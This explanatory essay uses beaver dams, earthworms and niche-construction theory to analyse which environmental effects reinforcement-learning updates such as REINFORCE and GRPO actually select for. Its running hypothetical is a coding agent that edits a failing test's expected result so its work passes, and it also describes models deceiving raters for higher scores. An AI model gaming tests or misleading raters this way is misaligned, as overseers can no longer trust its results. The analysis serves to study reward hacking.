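# Which environmental effects of a trained model training actually selects for

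## Beaver dams, earthworm soils and the test that separates them

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring procedure grades the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into chat assistants and into agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. During training, the model also affects its surroundings. It creates and changes files, influences what the people who judge its answers believe, and occasionally alters the code that computes its grade. Some of these effects influence the grade, and therefore what the model becomes. Others occur only because they accompany something that earned a good grade, or for reasons unrelated to the grading.

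The difference helps predict what a model will do after more training. Further training will tend to strengthen and refine an effect on the surroundings that raises the grade. If the effect is only a by-product of something else, what happens to it depends on that other thing, and a developer who wants to remove it has to look for the cause there.

Evolutionary biologists have already worked through a version of this problem. Beavers dam streams, seabirds fertilise the islands they nest on, and earthworms turn over soil. Biologists usually count the dam as an adaptation, because natural selection favoured dam-building for the dam's effects, but they don't count the seabirds' droppings as one, even though these can turn an island green. It took some decades to clarify why the two cases should be treated differently, and the earthworm's case is still open to argument.

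### A coding agent and what it leaves behind

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to repair broken programs. The agent receives a folder with a program and a set of automatic tests, a few of which fail. In one attempt, it writes two small scripts that print intermediate values, and these help it find a faulty function. It rewrites the function, and then all the tests but one pass. It opens the file with the remaining test and changes the expected result to whatever the program returns. It never deletes the two scripts. When the agent stops, a checking program runs the tests and outputs 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails.

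That number is the *reward*. For training purposes, the model inside the agent is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When a test keeps failing, the policy might give a probability of 90% to reading more of the program and 2% to opening the test file. The training algorithm draws actions from these probabilities, so the same folder leads to different attempts. An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour that earns a single reward, here a whole attempt at one folder. From a batch of episodes and their rewards, the algorithm computes an *update*, which is one change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Roughly, the update makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable and those in low-scoring episodes less probable.

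Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no automatic test, so the reward has to come from a *rater*, a person or another model whose judgement of an output becomes training feedback. People rate slowly and cost money, so developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from past ratings to predict how a rater would score an output, and use its predictions as the reward. The choice of grader matters because a rater who looked through the coding agent's folder would notice the leftover scripts and might mark the work down for them, whereas the checking program only runs the tests.

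When the checking program determines the reward, the repaired function raises it. So does the edited test, provided that the program runs the agent's edited copy. Both effects are *inside the feedback loop*, meaning that through them the model's action changes the credit that the same action receives in an update. The leftover scripts are outside it, because the reward would have been 1 with or without them. An update from this successful episode will still probably make leaving scripts behind a little more likely, because the single reward covers the whole attempt and doesn't indicate which actions produced it. Someone who watched the habit grow over a few thousand episodes could easily conclude, wrongly, that leaving scripts behind raises the reward.

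### Genes with effects outside the body

A phenotype, in the ordinary sense, is the traits an organism shows, such as its colour, build and behaviour. Genes influence these traits, and many genes exist in several versions, called alleles. An allele that leads its carriers to leave more offspring becomes more common. The British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that there is no good reason to count only the effects a gene has within the body. Genes in a beaver lead it to gather twigs and build a dam. Genes in a cuckoo chick lead a bird of another species to feed it as its own. An *extended phenotype* is an effect of a gene outside the body that carries it, favoured because it helps that gene to spread.

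In the standard explanation of the beaver dam, some beavers carry an allele that makes them pile up branches a little differently. Their dam holds back more water, the deeper lake protects the lodge, and more of their young survive. The young carry the allele too, so it spreads over the generations until hardly any beavers build the old way. *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006) describes this standard account, in which evolutionary theory explains the dam by its benefit to the underlying genes, exactly as it would explain a trait inside the body. The story is schematic, because the rival alleles are long gone and biologists have to infer the competition from what dams do for beavers today.

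Dawkins set a limit on the idea in 2004, in a reply to three critics titled "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended". He wrote that extended phenotypes deserve the name only where one can regard them as "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". People had often asked him whether an architect's buildings belong to the architect's extended phenotype. He answered no, because a building's success or failure does not change how common the architect's genes are. This is true even though some genetic differences between architects may well show in their work.

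A second term, *niche construction*, includes the effects that Dawkins left out. It means any change organisms make to their surroundings that alters selection on them, whether or not the change is an adaptation. Its advocates have often defined it more broadly. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, note that the usual definition includes every change that organisms bring about, for themselves or for others and over any length of time, even the layer of warm moist air around a mammal and the chemistry of the ground under a decomposing body. In practice, researchers need a narrower definition. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, give two criteria for niche construction. An organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on a recipient, which may be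 the organism's own species or another. If the recipient population then evolves in response, a third criterion is met and the process counts as evolution by niche construction.

Neither criterion requires a benefit to the gene behind the modification, so niche construction differs from an extended phenotype, which involves feedback to the particular genes that produce it. A dam also changes selection on many other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, and Laland and colleagues count all of that as niche construction. The dam may also outlast its builders, so that their descendants inherit a modified environment along with their genes. Niche construction need not have a genetic basis either. Farming is learned, yet people who farmed and ate starchy foods created selection for extra copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva.

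The two camps have not always been friendly. Dawkins called niche construction "a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". The paper by Scott-Phillips and colleagues is an unusual collaboration between them. It began as a manuscript by four sceptics, who sent it to Kevin Laland, a leading advocate, for comments and ended up writing it with him. They still disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or just one source of the conditions under which natural selection operates, but they agree on how to classify the examples. Seabird guano, which turns island shrub into lush grassland, is neither an adaptation nor an extended phenotype, though both sides accept that it has a large effect on the island.

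### A fox in the snow and a tube of coloured balls

The distinction is older than either term. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams complained that his colleagues saw adaptations wherever they saw benefits. He described a fox walking to a hen house after heavy snow. On the first trip the fox forces its way through. On later trips it follows the furrow and saves time and energy, perhaps enough to decide whether it survives the winter. The design of the paw makes sense as equipment for walking and running, not for building paths, and a foot that walks will press down snow whether or not a path is useful. Williams called such a benefit fortuitous, and kept "adaptation" for cases in which the benefit explains why the trait is there.

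A fox's paws make paths that benefit that same fox, but this doesn't show that the paws were selected for making paths. One would also have to show that foxes inherited differences in their paws, that these differences made some paths better than others, and that one kind of paw prevailed because it made better paths.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the distinction its current vocabulary in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy as an example. The toy is a closed tube containing several discs with holes in them, and the holes get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and balls of the same size all have the same colour. When you shake the tube, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but not for being green, since colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole. In Sober's terms,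 there is *selection for* smallness, the property that causes success, and only *selection of* greenness, which the smallest balls also happen to have.

Colour and size are perfectly correlated in the toy, so looking at the pile at the bottom can't show which of them determined which balls fell through. To find out, we need either to know the mechanism (the holes let balls through by size) or to intervene, for example by painting some of the small balls red and shaking the toy again. From here on, a *by-product* is an effect of a selected trait that played no part in the trait's selection.

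Laland and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that feedback to the constructor does not rule out a by-product, though they say evolutionary biologists typically assume it does. In these models, one gene leads an organism to change its surroundings, and the value of a second gene depends on those surroundings. The change favours one version of the second gene. If that version occurs in the same organisms as the version behind the change more often than chance would predict, then as it spreads, the version behind the change spreads too, sometimes until every member of the population has both. The constructing trait has then indirectly caused its own success without giving any direct advantage. Laland and colleagues classify this as selection of the trait without selection for it. These results come from models and don't show how often this happens in nature.

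### Three conditions

Dawkins's restriction, read together with the points from Williams and Sober, comes down to three conditions. An effect on the surroundings is something that selection favoured, and more than a by-product, when all of them hold:

1. **Heritable difference.** Heritable variation in the producer changes the effect.
2. **Effect on success.** The effect changes the producer's success.
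3. **Differential benefit.** The benefit falls more on variants that produce the effect than on those that do not.

Human dairy farming shows why the condition of heritable difference is needed. All human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, and the alleles that allow it are common where people have a long history of keeping dairy animals. Herding changed people's environment, and the new environment favored the alleles for digesting milk. But there are no genes for dairy farming, as Scott-Phillips and colleagues put it, so selection had no genetic differences in dairy farming ability to act on. If farming spread because of its benefits, it spread by people copying one another.

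The fox example shows that an effect on success establishes little by itself, although it is the condition people tend to check first and often the only one they check. Differential benefit distinguishes more of the cases. Many environmental changes help the organisms that cause them but help their neighbors just as much. A variant that contributes nothing then benefits equally, so the variants that cause the improvement gain no advantage over it.

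The benefit has to go to the variant, not necessarily to the individual that carries it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, mention gut bacteria that release poisons against competing strains when they invade a new host. A single cell releases a tiny amount and may benefit no more than any other cell of its strain in the same region. The poison still favours the alleles that produce it, because the neighbours that benefit carry those alleles and the ones that die do not. The same is true of beaver dams, which are the work of families.

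The benefit has to be differential because of construction itself, and a difference in average success doesn't establish this. In models where a constructing gene travels along with another gene, carriers of the constructing gene fare better on average even if the other gene causes the whole advantage. The test is to compare organisms that have the same version of the second gene and differ only in whether they construct. If the advantage disappears, construction didn't cause it. Repainting the balls in Sober's tube tests the effect of color in the same way.

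A beaver's dam meets the conditions about as well as anything in nature does. Building behaviour has a genetic basis, the lake directly affects how the beavers live, and the family that builds the dam lives behind it. Other animals benefit too, including many that build nothing, but they do not compete with dam-building beavers for a place in the next generation of beavers.

Seabird guano is different at nearly every step. Birds may well inherit differences in how much they excrete and what it contains. The grass that grows on their droppings might improve nesting, or might just as easily worsen it. But all the birds on an island share the grass, so a bird whose droppings were poor in nutrients would nest in the same meadow as its neighbours and lose nothing. Digestion is useful in itself, which explains why birds produce guano whatever happens to the vegetation.

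The size of an environmental effect doesn't show whether selection favoured it. In the Negev desert, snails eat lichens that grow beneath the surface of limestone. To reach the lichens, they grind up and swallow rock, which they then excrete as soil, about one metric ton per hectare a year according to studies that Laland and colleagues cite in their 2005 paper. Selection favoured the feeding, which has trivial ecological consequences in itself. The soil is a by-product, although the whole desert ecosystem depends in part on it.

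By-products can matter more than adaptations, but one reason to keep the distinction is that selection can shape an adaptation in a way it cannot shape a mere effect. Laland and colleagues concede this point to a critic, the philosopher Kim Sterelny. A weaverbird's nest has a rich structure because better nests displaced worse ones over generations, whereas a heap of detritus has no such history, however large it grows. So we may expect effects that meet the conditions to be refined over time, and effects that don't to change, possibly a lot, without tending to become better made.

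### The earthworm

Earthworms seem at first to belong with the seabirds, because they enrich the soil over centuries by eating and digging. Sterelny classed soil-makers separately from beavers and termites for roughly this reason. A beaver has a big effect on its own world, whereas a soil-making animal has a small effect that matters only when it accumulates across a population. He thought that only effects like the beaver's have design properties.

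Laland and colleagues base their reply on the work of the physiologist J. Scott Turner, who argued in *The Extended Organism* (2000) that earthworms are poorly built for life on land because their bodies work more like those of freshwater animals. Chiu explains in a popular account that they produce large amounts of dilute urine and lose water so fast that a worm dug up on a sunny day may shrivel almost at once. The strength with which soil holds water is known as its matric potential, and an animal has to overcome it to draw water from the soil. Burrowing and related activities weaken this hold, so the worm can take in water to replace what it loses. On this account, the burrow does a job that differently built kidneys would do in another animal, and it benefits the individual worm within its own lifetime.

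The same digging also alters the chemistry of the soil and the way nutrients move through it, but these changes build up over many generations, and a single worm makes no noticeable difference to them. They almost certainly still feed back on later earthworms. Laland and Sterelny (the critic of 2005) suggest that the amount of topsoil and nutrients changes selection on alleles for the structure of the worm's skin and the quantity of mucus it secretes. This feedback doesn't reach the genes behind the digging, because a worm that digs little in a well-worked field has the same rich soil around it as one that digs a lot.

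The 2005 paper describes burrowing as both "beaver-like" and "bacteria-like". According to the paper, worms also modify selection both when they line their burrows with leaves and when they change the chemistry of the soil, but probably only the leaf-lining is an adaptation.

Earthworm physiology supports the condition of effect on success rather well, since a worm that cannot take up water dies. Differential benefit is plausible, because the worm that loosens the soil is the one lying in it. The argument from water uptake offers much less support for heritable difference. To show that selection favoured burrowing for its effect on water uptake, we would need evidence that worms inherit differences in how they burrow and that these differences affect how much water they get. Burrowing also gives a worm food and hides it from birds. Either of these could have driven its evolution, with easier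 water uptake as the kind of fortuitous benefit Williams described. Laland and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their 2016 paper, saying that for many well-known constructions nobody has yet demonstrated that the activity fed back on the evolution of the constructor.

*Soil invertebrates as ecosystem engineers*, a review of termites, ants and earthworms, separates "extended phenotype" engineers, which put their effort into building structures that keep conditions right for their growth, from "accidental" engineers, which spend their energy moving through the soil to wherever conditions are already good. Termites and ants are in the first group, but earthworms fall into both, depending on the species, so it may be wrong to treat them as a single case. The review classifies animals by where they put their effort, which is easier to observe than the history of their alleles but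 is weaker evidence.

Much of the disagreement goes away when the conditions for an extended phenotype are applied to one effect, by one route, over one timescale, rather than to earthworm soil as a whole. The same digging loosens soil, which lets a worm drink this week, and enriches it, which changes the skin of worms a thousand years from now. The first effect is a candidate adaptation, and the second is a by-product with respect to the genes for digging. Beaver dams need the same distinction. The lake behind a dam explains why beavers build, but its influence on the diseases they catch is a separate effect that feeds back to different genes by a different route.

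A by-product that works over a long timescale can still look purposeful. Laland and colleagues modelled a population in which one gene leads its carriers to add to a resource over many generations, and the resource changes selection on a second gene. When selection on the first gene stopped or reversed, the resource kept building up for some generations, so the second gene kept changing in the same direction. Someone who began observing then would see steady change in response to an activity that selection no longer favoured. Laland and Sterelny, who report the result, call this continued change evolutionary momentum. They note that it comes from specialised two-gene models, although other mathematical methods give consistent results.

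Like the burrow, the coding agent's scripts have two kinds of effect. Writing them helped the agent find the fault and so earn the reward, but leaving them in the folder had no effect on that reward. If the developer reused the folder for the next episode without cleaning it, the leftover scripts might help or hinder a later attempt and so affect reward over a longer timescale. That later reward may or may not be credited to the decision to leave them there.

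### When the surroundings are another animal

The problem is sharper with parasites, because they change the behaviour of another organism, which would behave differently anyway once it fell ill. An infected fish that swims slowly near the surface is easy prey for birds, which helps a parasite that needs to get into a bird to complete its life cycle. But sick fish are often sluggish, and a parasite that merely takes food from its host might produce the same result. The parasitologist Robert Poulin argued in 1995 that his field had been too quick to call such changes adaptive, and he proposed four criteria. The change should be complex; it should show signs of purposive design, fitting the parasite's needs too well for coincidence; it should have arisen independently in several lineages that face the same need; and researchers should have shown that it raises the fitness of the parasite (or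 of the host, where the change is the host's defence). The fitness criterion is the most direct, but on its own it would admit every symptom that happened to help the parasite. The others are circumstantial, and a simple change could well be real manipulation yet fail on complexity. The host also complicates matters because, unlike a heap of twigs, it is not raw material. Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, re-examines Dawkins's cases in terms of niche construction and finds the same contrast in parasites as in artefacts: one may assign the altered behaviour to the parasite's genes, or treat the host as part of an environment that exerts selection. A model's effects on its raters are closest to these cases. A rater who comes away persuaded may have given a higher score because of it, or may simply have read a good answer.

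### From alleles to updates

The conditions carry over to a training run if an action's probability replaces an allele's frequency and the update replaces reproduction. The fit is imperfect, and how imperfect depends on the update's formula for assigning credit. However, the evidence can be better than in biology, because nobody can rerun the evolution of beavers with dams that leak, but a developer can train the same model twice, with and without the link from an effect to the reward.

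An effect can also meet the conditions whether or not the developer wanted it. A cuckoo chick's hold over its foster parents is as much an extended phenotype as a beaver's dam, and an edited test can meet every condition that an honest repair meets. In the table, the checking program grades the work, as in the example above, except where noted.

| Condition | Beaver's dam | Counterpart in a training run | The coding agent |
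|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable difference | Alleles differ in the dams they lead to | Sampled episodes differ in whether the model takes the action, and an update can make the action more or less probable | Holds for the repair, the edited test and the leftover scripts alike |
| Effect on success | The lake changes how many young survive | The effect changes the reward | Holds for the repair. Holds for the edited test if the checking program runs the agent's copy, and fails if it restores the original first. Fails for the leftover scripts, unless a rater looks through the folder |
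| Differential benefit | The family that builds the dam gains more from it than beavers that build none | Episodes in which the model took the action gain more reward from the effect than episodes in which it did not | Holds for the repair and for an edited test that counts. Would fail for a change to a shared folder that helped every attempt equally |
| One effect, one route, one timescale | The lake, by way of survival, within the lives of the builders and their young | One effect, by way of one reward, within the stretch of behaviour that the reward covers | Writing the scripts helped within the episode. Leaving them could matter only by another route, such as a folder that the next episode reuses |

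## What a training update can register

An effect on the world can influence training only through the quantities that enter the update, so the formula for the update settles which effects can count. Many of the algorithms that developers use on language models descend from a rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams named REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, stated it for networks that choose their outputs at random. In current notation, the change to a single weight w after one sampled action is

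Δw = α × (R − b) × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here s is the situation, such as the text of a task together with everything the agent has done so far, and a is the action that the policy sampled in it, with probability π(a | s). For a language model, an action is usually one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The last factor in the formula is the slope of the logarithm of π(a | s) with respect to w. It is positive if a slightly larger w would have made the action more likely and negative if it would have made the action less likely. R is the reward that the algorithm credits to the action. The *baseline* b is a reference level that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, and practitioners call the difference R − b the advantage. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the step.

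An action that receives more reward than the baseline therefore becomes more probable, and one that receives less becomes less probable. The logarithm corrects for how often the policy samples each action. Its slope equals the slope of the probability divided by the probability, so a rare action gets a large push on the few occasions when it is sampled. Without this correction, common actions would gain probability just because they are sampled more often.

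Williams proved that the average update moves the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. The proof assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action and that the environment generates tasks and rewards in the same way throughout. He also gave a version of the update for episodes with a single reward at the end. It adds up the slopes for all the actions in the episode and multiplies the sum by the same R − b.

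### Three conditions in the formula

Williams works out the case of a unit with two possible outputs, and it fits the coding agent's choice between editing the failing test and leaving it alone. Let p be the probability of the edit, and let one weight control p through the S-shaped logistic function. The slope in the formula is then 1 − p when the agent edits the test and −p when it doesn't. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

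average Δw = α × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward when the agent makes the edit and R₀ the average reward when it doesn't. The baseline has dropped out, because its contributions from the two outcomes cancel.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the sampled behaviour varies. It is 0.25 if the agent edits the test in half of its attempts, about 0.02 if it does so in 2% of them, and zero if it always or never does. So an effect has to vary among the sampled actions before training can select it. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples, however high its reward would be.

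To change R₁ − R₀, an effect must also reach a reward that the algorithm credits to the action that caused it. The effect may instead arrive after the episode has ended, when the algorithm credits it to other actions or to none. It may change a human rater's beliefs while a frozen reward model computes the score. Or the developer may have decoupled the feedback, so that the reward for an action comes from somewhere the action can't affect. In all of these cases, a large effect may leave R₁ − R₀ unchanged.

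Training doesn't select for the coding agent's leftover scripts either. Deleting them makes no difference to the reward, so successful episodes where the agent left its scripts and those where it deleted them push the habit in opposite directions and cancel on average. The habit can still become more or less common by chance, as neutral alleles do, but a steady increase over thousands of episodes needs another explanation. The agent may write more scripts because they help, and so leave more behind, or weights that changed for some other reason may also affect whether it tidies up. Either would be selection of the habit without selection for it.

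Finally, the effect must change the credited reward relative to the baseline. If the baseline is a constant or an average of past rewards, anything that changes the reward changes it by the same amount relative to the baseline, so this condition adds nothing to the previous one. It adds a further requirement when the baseline itself responds to the effect.

An uncredited effect can also affect training by changing s. Suppose an agent leaves its folder messy early in an episode and then has to work in it. The update adjusts how the agent behaves in messy folders, which it would otherwise rarely encounter. If the mess has no influence on the reward, training doesn't favour making it, but the mess has still changed the conditions under which training shapes the rest of the agent's behaviour. This is niche construction without adaptation, like the earthworm's enrichment of the soil.

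### Shared and private effects

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, has a baseline that changes with the rewards the model's answers receive. PPO, an older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training this second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and applies the result to every token in the answer. The full objective also limits how far one update can shift a probability and penalises drift away from a reference model, but neither term contains information about what an answer did in the world.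 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

The following result for shared effects is derived from the formula, not from experiments. If four answers to one prompt get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, so the third answer has an advantage of 0.1. Suppose the third answer now affects the grading, and compare two baselines, the group mean and a value the developer has fixed at 0.5.

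| Effect of the third answer | Rewards | Group mean | Its advantage over the group mean | The same, divided by the standard deviation | Its advantage over a fixed baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Raises its own reward by 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 1.1 |
| Raises all four rewards by 1 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
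| Lowers the other three by 1 | −0.8, −0.6, 0.6, −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 0.1 |

The third answer's advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.85 when it raises only its own reward, but stays at 0.1 when it raises every answer's reward equally, because the mean then rises by as much as its own reward. Its reward is 1.6 in both cases, and its effect on the world may be the same too.

In general, suppose that one of n answers raises its own reward by c and each of the others by s. The total rises by c + (n − 1)s and the mean by that amount divided by n. Before any scaling by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage therefore changes by

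c − [c + (n − 1)s] / n = (c − s)(n − 1) / n

The fraction (n − 1)/n appears because the mean that an answer's reward is compared with includes that reward. It is 3/4 for a group of four and 63/64 for a group of 64, so it hardly matters in practice. Some algorithms leave the answer's own reward out of the mean, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that for given rewards this only multiplies the advantage by n/(n − 1). With those algorithms, the change is c − s.

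The difference c − s expresses the biological condition of differential benefit in algebraic form. Every bird on the island shares the benefit of seabird guano, so s equals c and the difference is zero. If several answers in a group produce the effect, each still ends up ahead of those that don't by c − s. If all of them produce it, the effect puts none ahead of the others. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent.

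Under the fixed baseline, the update credits the whole of c, regardless of s. The other answers' rewards also rise by s, which strengthens whatever those answers happened to do, but the policy drew them independently, so this favours no particular behaviour on average. This is like measuring a bird's success against a set number of chicks rather than against its neighbours. So when one attempt improves a folder that all attempts share, training may select for the improvement under one algorithm but not under another, even with the same model and folder. Ecology determines which organisms compete with each other, whereas the developer of a training run determines which answers compete by choosing a baseline, probably with quite different considerations in mind.

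In the last row of the table, an answer that lowers the others' rewards without changing its own gains exactly as much over the group mean as one that improves its own. If answers could affect each other this way, GRPO would strengthen the effect until every answer lowered the rewards of the rest, and the average reward would fall. Conversely, an answer that raised its own reward by 0.5 and everyone else's by 1 would lose 0.375 of advantage, although it made the whole group better off. Williams's theorem rules out neither outcome, because it requires a baseline that is independent of the sampled action, which here is the answer. If an answer can change the others' rewards, their mean depends on it, even if the algorithm leaves out the answer's own reward.

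This can happen only if attempts can affect each other's rewards, for example through a shared folder or server, or through a grader that compares several answers. If each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment and the grader scores it separately, s is zero and every effect on reward is private.

A shared effect that adds the same amount to every reward leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so dividing by it doesn't restore the effect. Dividing does compress a private effect, because an answer with a reward far above the others also raises the standard deviation. When the standard deviation is computed over the group itself, no answer's scaled advantage can exceed the square root of n − 1, where n is the group size. For a group of four, that limit is about 1.73. Beyond a certain point, a larger private effect on reward barely increases the answer's scaled advantage.

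The division also changes how much different prompts count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that it gives more weight to questions with little spread in their rewards, which the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the example of a group of eight that splits seven to one. If there is only one success, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65, whereas it raises the advantage of a success in an evenly split group from 0.5 to 1. So if the coding agent can hardly ever repair a certain program honestly, and the only one of eight attempts to pass did so by editing the test, the division reinforces that attempt unusually strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the expression with c and s gives the change in credit directly.

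### Imitation of fixed data

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to imitate text. The developer takes a recorded passage, and the algorithm raises the probability of each token that actually came next. If a* is the recorded token, the update is

Δw = α × ∂ log π(a* | s) / ∂w

Here a* comes from a file, not from sampling the policy, and a constant 1 replaces R − b. During such an update the model does nothing whose effects could matter, and even if it did, the formula has no term for those effects. Suppose one model's answers would persuade every reader and another's would persuade nobody. Both models get the same update from the same passage if they assign it the same probabilities and those probabilities respond in the same way to changes in the models' weights.

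A model trained to imitate recorded text may still affect the people who use it, for example by persuading them. The writers of that text may have been persuasive because it benefited them, and the model can learn their persuasive style along with everything else. But any selection for persuading people took place among the writers, so the model's persuasiveness is a by-product of its own training.

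But the data have to be fixed independently of the model. Suppose a developer samples answers from the model, discards those that fail a test and trains the model to imitate the rest. Each answer contributes to the update with a weight of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. This is Williams's rule with a baseline of zero, so training again selects for whatever helped answers pass the test, even if the developer still calls it imitation.

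### How far the comparison with evolution goes

The formula for the two-option case closely resembles one in population genetics. In the simplest case, without mutation or sex, suppose an allele has frequency p, and let W₁ and W₀ be the average numbers of offspring of individuals with and without it. In one generation, the allele's frequency changes by p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀), divided by the average number of offspring in the whole population. Both formulas multiply variation by a difference in success, which is why the biological conditions carry over to training as well as they do.

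Both are also slow to spread behaviours that start out rare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves, for a model of inherited behaviour, that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is initially rare, and that the time needed no longer depends on this rarity once individuals can pass on what they learn. Training has the same difficulty with an exploit that the policy tries once in a million attempts, unless improving at something related also makes the exploit more likely.

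In the same model, natural selection and a training update can favour different behaviour. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds for everybody, say action A with a probability of 70% and action B otherwise. Only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce, so a lineage that always chooses A dies out the first time B is correct. Lo and Zhao show that the fastest-growing lineage matches the odds, with 70% of its members choosing A and 30% choosing B. An update that gave a reward of 1 for each correct choice would push the policy towards always choosing A, because this yields an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.58 for the split. The results differ because a lineage's growth is multiplied across generations, so a single generation without offspring ends it, while a reward of zero only lowers the average. An effect that makes success steadier without increasing its average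 can therefore spread in a population, but Williams's rule does not systematically reinforce it.

Evolution and training also differ in what competes. An organism lives or dies as a whole, and all its genes share the result. A training run usually contains a single network, and the attempts in a batch are samples from the same weights that leave no descendants. The algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would have altered the probability of the sampled actions, then changes all the weights together. Mutation has no such guidance. The algorithm can also divide the credit within an attempt. DeepSeekMath describes a version in which a grader scores each step of a solution and a token gets credit only for the steps that end at or after it. By contrast, the number of offspring a beaver leaves reflects the combined effect of its dam, its teeth and its other traits. In these respects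 an update is closer to learning within one lifetime than to evolution.

These differences don't affect the three conditions, which come from the update formula rather than from biology. They do weaken arguments that borrow other conclusions from biology, especially the conclusion that selection produces selfish creatures. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will satisfy the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in fitness, and heredity), and that competition will therefore favour selfish systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. Developers copy ideas from rival lineages, redesign systems in large leaps and choose with some foresight what to keep. Boudry and Friederich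 compare this to domestication, in which people control reproduction and which has made many dogs meek. They add that talk of selfish replicators explains little when people do the selecting. For example, breeders' taste already accounts for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, without any need to describe the spaniel's genes as manipulating the breeders.

This is persuasive about choosing which systems to build and release, the subject Boudry and Friederich discuss, but weaker for updates. A program that runs tests has no foresight, and a developer can't inspect every episode before the algorithm learns from it. The developer chooses the scoring procedure with a purpose in mind, but the updates favour whatever raises the score, including editing the test. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, and this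 seems the better model of a training run. Similarly, Lo and Zhao find that when agents generate and test variants of themselves using an evaluation with the wrong target, trying more variants only brings them to that target sooner.

The debate has continued in 2026. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One objection is that developers are not the only selectors, because a downstream platform may favour models that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, as the history of crops and dogs shows. Another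 is that breeders chose animals for traits such as fur and milk, which don't affect control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that genes have interests because their own future frequency is at stake, whereas a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Müller and his co-authors reply that deception already emerges from training. Under the update formula, these claims concern different stages. Once the weights are fixed, misleading a user doesn't change them, so Boudry is right about a deployed model that nobody trains further. During training, a false statement that wins a higher rating raises R for the tokens in that statement. Deceiving the rater therefore affects the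 update, whether or not the model has any interests. If the developer later trains on users' ratings, deceiving users can affect updates in the same way.

Other papers from 2026 divide along similar lines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and expects selection for usefulness to produce sycophancy, not a drive to dominate. That prediction fits models rewarded for people's approval, but flattery earns nothing for a coding agent rewarded only by a test program. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) agrees that AI evolution will differ radically from biological evolution, and notes that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues instead that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural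 selection. Even in that paper, mutual benefit isn't enough to make selection favour systems that help humans. Below a minimum "targeting accuracy", selection favours no alignment at all, much as a shared benefit fails when s is as large as c.

Selection among whole models is an *outer loop*, a slower process around the updates, such as copying the best of several models or choosing which one to release. The comparison with organisms fits better here, because each model succeeds or fails as a unit. An outer loop can also select for effects that the updates don't. Suppose a developer trains eight models with GRPO, gives each its own shared folder, and keeps the one with the highest average score. In one model, some attempts happen to improve the folder for all of that model's other attempts. The group mean cancels this benefit, so it doesn't cause any update to strengthen the habit. But the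 benefit raises the model's average score above the others, so the developer keeps that model and its habit of improving the folder.

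## Causal diagrams and the retraining comparison

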